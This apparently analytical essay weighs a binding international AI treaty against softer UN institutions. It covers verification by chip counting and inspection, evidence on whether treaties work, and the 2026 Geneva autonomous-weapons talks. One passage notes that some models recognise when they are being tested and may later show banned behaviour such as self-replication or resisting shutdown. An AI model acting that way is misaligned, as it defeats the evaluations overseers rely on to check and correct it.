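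Voluntary promises are a poor substitute for a binding treaty when companies and countries are competing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that leading companies fell short of their safety commitments and rushed out products. It also describes American and Chinese lawmakers retreating from strict rules for fear of losing ground to the other country. In 2026 several AI executives called for a slowdown, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A company that slows down alone may lose its position to one that doesn't. A treaty could remove the fear of falling behind if it covered all the main competitors and each could check on the others.

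This is a strong argument for enforceable rules, but it doesn't prove that a treaty is the right way to get them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this point about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book behind MIRI's proposal. Even if superintelligence would be catastrophic, it doesn't follow that a treaty is the best remedy or that it must come now, and the book argues for those two claims far less fully than for the danger itself.

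### Objections and replies

**The rules may be outdated by the time they take effect.** A fixed limit on training computation gets weaker over time because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, and they can improve a model after training by letting it "think" for longer. Ansari notes that the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a general-purpose model faces extra duties, already has this problem.

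Scher and colleagues reply that a treaty can include a way to update its limits. In their draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but after 30 days the change needs approval from the United States and China. They would also ban research into more efficient training. The update procedure is sensible, but other governments would have to accept future rules written by two rivals. The research ban would restrict much ordinary computer science. Bans on particular uses need less updating, since a rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons does not depend on how anyone trained the system.

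**The leading states may stay out.** The United States voted against even the Scientific Panel. The Brussels Times reported that in September 2026, executives convened by Donald Trump signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. The Red Lines campaign replies that middle powers and civil society produced the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty without the largest military powers. It also notes that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails for AI at their 2026 summit.

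The mine ban is a reasonable precedent for some red lines, because a country can stop its own police from using social scoring whatever the United States does. It is a poor precedent for limits on frontier training, because most of the relevant computing power would be outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months. They also say that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They hope that leaders will change their minds when they understand the risk, and that other states will then join to keep their access to AI chips.

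**Nobody has settled the definitions.** The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft limits computation instead. The red lines have similar problems. Diplomats have argued for years about what "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires, and persuasion "beyond human expert levels" would be at least as hard to define.

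The campaign answers that the purpose of negotiations is to work out definitions. It reports that the same six subjects, including loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, came up independently at all of its workshops. This suggests that participants worry about the same things. It is weaker evidence that governments could agree on wording, because the campaign organised the workshops and agreeing on a topic is much easier than agreeing on a legal test.

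### How verification would work

According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board describes verification as including independent checks on how a developer trained a system, what the system can do and whether safety tests took place. Most technical work on verification starts with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and they are expensive, specialised and hard to make.

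Baker and colleagues divide the job into four questions:

1. Did the developer really do what it declared?
2. Did the declared work follow the rules?
3. Did anyone use a known data centre for undeclared work?
4. Are there hidden data centres?

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the whole scheme is roughly as strong as the weakest.

The process begins with declarations. Under the MIRI draft, governments would list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, giving its location and the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. They would update the list every 90 days. Developers would also declare their code, training data and finished models. Since these are valuable secrets, Baker and colleagues suggest testing them on computers that both sides trust and that release little more than a pass or a fail.

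Inspectors then have to count the chips. New ones are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms supply the special memory the chips need. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. But the data centres that Epoch located held only 15% of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably find many more.

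Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is being used for. The main methods for determining how chips are used and for detecting hidden sites are at very different stages of development.

| Method | What it adds | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Confirm that declared chips are present, or switched off | Available now |
| Records on the chip | The most detailed account of what a chip did | Some security features exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
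| Taps on the network | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Early designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate whether a site did more computing than it declared | Meters exist; reliable ways to interpret them for this purpose do not |
| Intelligence agencies | Look for hidden sites and secret projects | Available now, with uncertain success |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Reveal cheating that instruments miss | Available now, but dependent on insiders' willingness to talk |

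Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Secure records on the chip, for example, would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Anyone who wants a treaty in the early 2030s therefore has good reason to fund this research now, whatever happens in the negotiations. He also argues that the chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

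Work on verification has made some progress. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic, using security features on existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for a device that records the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, so that inspectors can check it later. The design is only schematic and does not address hidden data centres.

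If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, they can already use the cruder option of requiring the owner to switch the chips off and checking that they stay off. The missing technology for identifying what chips are doing is therefore not essential to a treaty, but without it governments would have to give up many harmless uses of AI, which makes them less likely to sign.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), another large study, considers several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, according to a summary by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it uses much the same tools as the other studies, including inspectors, a register of chip locations, satellites and protection for whistleblowers. This overlap offers only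 limited reassurance that the tools would work, because several authors worked on more than one of the studies and few of the technical methods have faced a serious attempt to cheat.

### A worked example

Suppose that a treaty bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and a developer wants to complete one secretly in 90 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip completes:

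10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 32,000 chips. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates, these chips would draw around 32 megawatts and need large cooling equipment visible to satellites.

If better methods produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the developer would need only 3,200 chips and about 3 megawatts, and the cooling equipment would look much like that of a hospital or an office building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size, including one of 3.2 megawatts. The test was small and used only public data, so it doesn't show what an intelligence agency could find. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites containing even 10,000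 to 100,000 chips.

The new run would also use only 10^25 operations, so it would be legal unless the parties had lowered the limit. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about two years, and many treaties take longer than that to be ratified.

Under the same assumptions, a run of 10^27 operations needs about 320,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide, while a run of 10^24, the limit in the MIRI draft, needs only about 320. A lower limit gives more protection against dangerous models but is much harder to police. Satellites would be little help in finding so few chips, so enforcing the MIRI draft would have to rely on sales records, local police and informants.

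Baker and colleagues don't expect any limit to hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences for when many others can afford the same abilities. On that view, a treaty that works for five years could still be worth having.

### What chip counting cannot check

Many of the proposed red lines have little to do with large training runs. A government could use a small or freely available model for social scoring, to choose targets for a weapon or to help run its nuclear forces, without changing the number of chips it declares. Criminals could also use such models to make child sexual abuse material. Baker and colleagues limit most of their scheme to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly because checking anything smaller would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers.

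Some of these bans are easy to check in other ways. For example, a regulator can ask a public chatbot whether it is a machine and check the answer. Secret military and police uses are much harder to check, and a treaty would have to depend on leaks, intelligence and the other side's willingness to open its command systems. Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty. Ministers and UN officials called for treaty talks on these weapons to begin in November 2026.

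Verifying a ban on dangerous behaviour, such as self-replication or resisting shutdown, requires testing the model itself. Counting chips can help inspectors find out which models exist, but inspectors still need a test that every party trusts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI testing with nuclear arms control, where experts can compare physical measurements with an objective standard. No equivalent exists for AI. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so a model that passes may still show the banned behaviour later.

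### Technical feasibility and political consent

The design studies make a good case that governments could detect very large violations today and smaller ones after more research. Those conclusions depend on assumptions, which the authors generally state. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, left out legal and commercial obstacles, did not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and assumed that the treaty would not cover ordinary consumer chips.

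Governments may refuse to consent to verification even if it is technically feasible. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets foreigners switch the chips off, because it would give great power to the few countries that produce them, above all the United States. The MIRI draft would go further and let American and Chinese officials veto training runs in each other's data centres. Better technology could make inspections less intrusive, but each government would still have to decide that an unrestrained rival is a greater threat than the inspectors.

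## What earlier treaty negotiations show

Countries have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. They combined the results of the 82 better studies in a statistical analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

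Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child tended to have more child labour afterwards. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

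The researchers also compared four design features in the treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results, where enforcement means that a court, committee or similar authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Treaties also seemed to work better when fewer countries negotiated them. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, mentioned groups of fewer than about five. Both findings count against having 193 countries negotiate an AI treaty with vague duties.

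The treaties' effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller after ratification, and absent once a treaty was in force, according to Steven Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The researchers infer that the publicity and personal contact of a negotiation may matter more than the legal duty. This helps the case for soft institutions, since a yearly dialogue also provides both. But the talks studied all ended in a treaty, so nobody knows whether talks without that goal have the same effect.

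These results may not apply directly to AI. The studies did not compare treaties with soft institutions, and they left out agreements between two countries, such as the START nuclear treaties, which may be the closest model for a deal between the United States and China. It is also hard to measure the success of a treaty meant to prevent a rare disaster.

A more basic problem is that countries choose which treaties to join, so those that join differ from the rest to begin with. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) reran 94 statistical tests from 16 earlier studies. Membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) appeared to have a statistically significant effect on 34% of outcomes that had little or nothing to do with trade, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. This casts doubt on the one success Hoffman and colleagues found, and the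 same bias could hide real effects elsewhere.

Case studies of arms control give more weight to inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) attributes much of the success of the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements to inspectors, and violations of the Biological Weapons Convention to the lack of a formal verification system. This may not contradict the statistics, because in many fields "oversight" means a committee that reads governments' own reports, which is a much weaker check than on-site inspection.

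### Ozone and climate

Two environmental problems began with the same kind of treaty, a framework convention with no binding limits, and had very different results.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | 1985 | 1992 |
| First binding limits | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
| Limits in force | 1989 | 2005 |
| United States | Ratified, with unanimous Senate approval | Never ratified |
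| Result | Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95% | Global emissions kept rising |

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), attributes the difference mainly to American self-interest. The United States had so much to lose from a damaged ozone layer that cutting the chemicals would have been worthwhile even if no other country did, and American companies were leading the search for substitutes. Influential studies suggested that the United States would lose more than it gained from Kyoto even if every party complied. Kyoto also set no limits on emissions from China, which was soon to be the largest emitter.

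Sunstein argues that the Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because it did not have to solve a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of problem treaties are supposed to solve. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by cheating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), Daniel Magraw, a US official for much of the period, doubts that cost-benefit calculations drove American policy. He blames a Congress opposed to regulation and a Bush administration hostile to international law and close to the oil industry. He adds that climate change involves far more economic activities than ozone depletion does, and that its science was much less certain.

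The Montreal Protocol was also well designed. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a consensus, so one reluctant government cannot stop them. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Governments agreed to it before the evidence was complete. Scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica only in 1985, and were still arguing about its cause when the negotiators finished.

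Limits on frontier AI look more like the climate case than the ozone case in most ways, although a handful of companies supply the essential product in AI, as they did with ozone. Ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes, but a country that gives up frontier models has no obvious replacement for the economic and military advantages it expects from them. The country with the most computing power would give up the most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI develops faster than the problems climate treaties address, involves more varied actors and creates more immediate competition.

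Some red lines are more like the ozone case. A government that keeps AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons is probably safer even if its rivals do not follow, so it would not be strongly tempted to cheat on a treaty. Governments could also change their view of frontier models. If American leaders became convinced that nobody could control a superintelligent system, they would no longer see an advantage in building one first. The Scientific Panel's evidence could therefore make a treaty more likely if the governments building frontier AI believe it.

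Another risk of starting with a framework convention is that states may never agree on the details. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons without providing for inspections. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid for AI, with a wide scope but specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. That would avoid an empty first treaty, but states are unlikely to agree yet on the issues that matter most to the race between the United States and China.

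### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only binding AI treaty that governments have finished, and it shows that such a treaty may change little. The Council's members negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but China took no part.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty requires members to assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to complain when a system seriously affects their rights. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that governments have a lot of freedom in dealing with private companies. Norway promised to apply the treaty's principles to them, while Ukraine said only that it would take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely largely on its AI Act, which it passed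 before the treaty opened for signature, so the treaty adds few duties for companies there.

The exemptions for defence and national security are also broad. Activities that protect national security must still respect international law, but in practice each government decides first which activities qualify.

The conference that will receive members' reports can discuss problems and make recommendations but cannot fine or expel anyone, so the treaty lacks the one design feature that Hoffman and colleagues linked to better results. The conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force. That requires five ratifications, including three from Council members. On 23 October 2026, the database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May, which does not count towards those three. The United States signed under President Biden, but his successor's administration rejects global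 governance of AI.

Two years is not unusually long for a treaty to gather ratifications. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime had the same ratification threshold and took about two years and four months to reach it. Dozens of countries have since joined, including the United States, and the AI convention could grow in the same way. So far, though, it is weak evidence that a binding treaty gets results sooner than a soft institution, because the UN's Panel and Dialogue were both at work within two years of the Global Digital Compact.

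### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's longest-running effort to make rules for AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In 2013, countries agreed to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. A formal expert group began work in 2017 and produced 11 non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023, the group's members agreed to draft "elements of an instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

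Outside that forum, states overwhelmingly supported rules. The General Assembly voted 152 to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024 for resolutions that expressed concern about the weapons and called for more work on them. Russia voted against both. In 2025 more than 150 states again voted in favour, but the United States joined Russia in voting against. None of these resolutions started treaty negotiations. Guterres had asked for a treaty by the end of 2026, so the convention's Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026, was the last realistic chance to begin negotiating one on his schedule.

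The conference opened with some momentum. The experts had adopted a report by consensus in September, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it "not the ceiling" but "the floor", according to the Future of Life Institute. At the conference's midpoint, campaigners counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to finish a binding agreement within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

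The conference had 128 members and decided by consensus, so any participating state could block a decision by objecting. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the text.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
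| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Overnight | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version shortly before five in the morning. Work on the instrument will continue until 2028, and states have not decided whether it will be binding.

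### How the consensus rule weakened the text

If a conference that works by consensus fails to agree, the existing rules stay in place. The United States and Russia did not want new rules, so they could wait while the majority made concessions. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind, which left the others with nothing to offer him except a weaker text. The final wording requires consensus on the instrument itself, so any member can block it again in 2028.

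The United States and Russia have objected to a treaty for years, arguing that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States has also said that autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians, and in 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead of a treaty. Russia has complained that there is no agreed definition of these weapons. Supporters of a treaty reply that the weapons raise new problems. For instance, the laws of war require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians but do not specify how much control a person must keep over a machine that makes the distinction.

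The best argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the major military powers involved. A treaty without them would not govern the armies most likely to use the weapons. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The mandate advanced from drafting "elements of an instrument" to drafting an instrument, which is a small gain after 13 years. The convention's members have not agreed on new restrictions on any weapon since the mid-1990s.

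States that want a treaty can negotiate it outside a deadlocked forum, as they did with landmines. In 1996, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate one without a veto, and 122 of them signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined, and the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and the treaty's limits became clearer in 2025, when Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack.

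Supporters of a treaty can also get round a veto by going to the General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce through public shame than the mine ban is. Landmines are easy to recognise, but two drones that look identical may differ only in their software. An agreement among willing states could still stop its members from buying or using such weapons, and would give them a common definition to urge other states to adopt.

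### Two readings of the weapons talks

American and Russian opposition decided the outcome in Geneva, which people who favour soft institutions can take as evidence that binding talks stall when major powers object. But the two governments had that power only because the talks required consensus. Under the rules that produced the mine ban, they could have refused to join a treaty but could not have stopped the other 98 states from writing one, although their absence would have limited what it achieved.

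Treaty advocates can fairly object that 13 years of discussion, with no deadline and no obligation to decide anything, produced no treaty while armies began using AI to find targets and guide drones. But the discussions also helped treaty supporters. Campaigners counted 26 states in favour of a ban in 2018, and 98 backed a binding agreement in 2026. The two demands are not identical, but the increase is large. Any future negotiators, inside or outside the convention, can also use the September report as a starting text.

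The discussions did not persuade the governments that mattered most. Russia remained opposed, and the United States went from supporting the Assembly's resolutions to voting against them, apparently because its government changed rather than because of anything said in Geneva. The Global Dialogue on AI may have even less influence, since its participants are not drafting any instrument. One advantage it has over the weapons talks is that it belongs to the General Assembly, where a majority can open treaty negotiations even if one or two states object.
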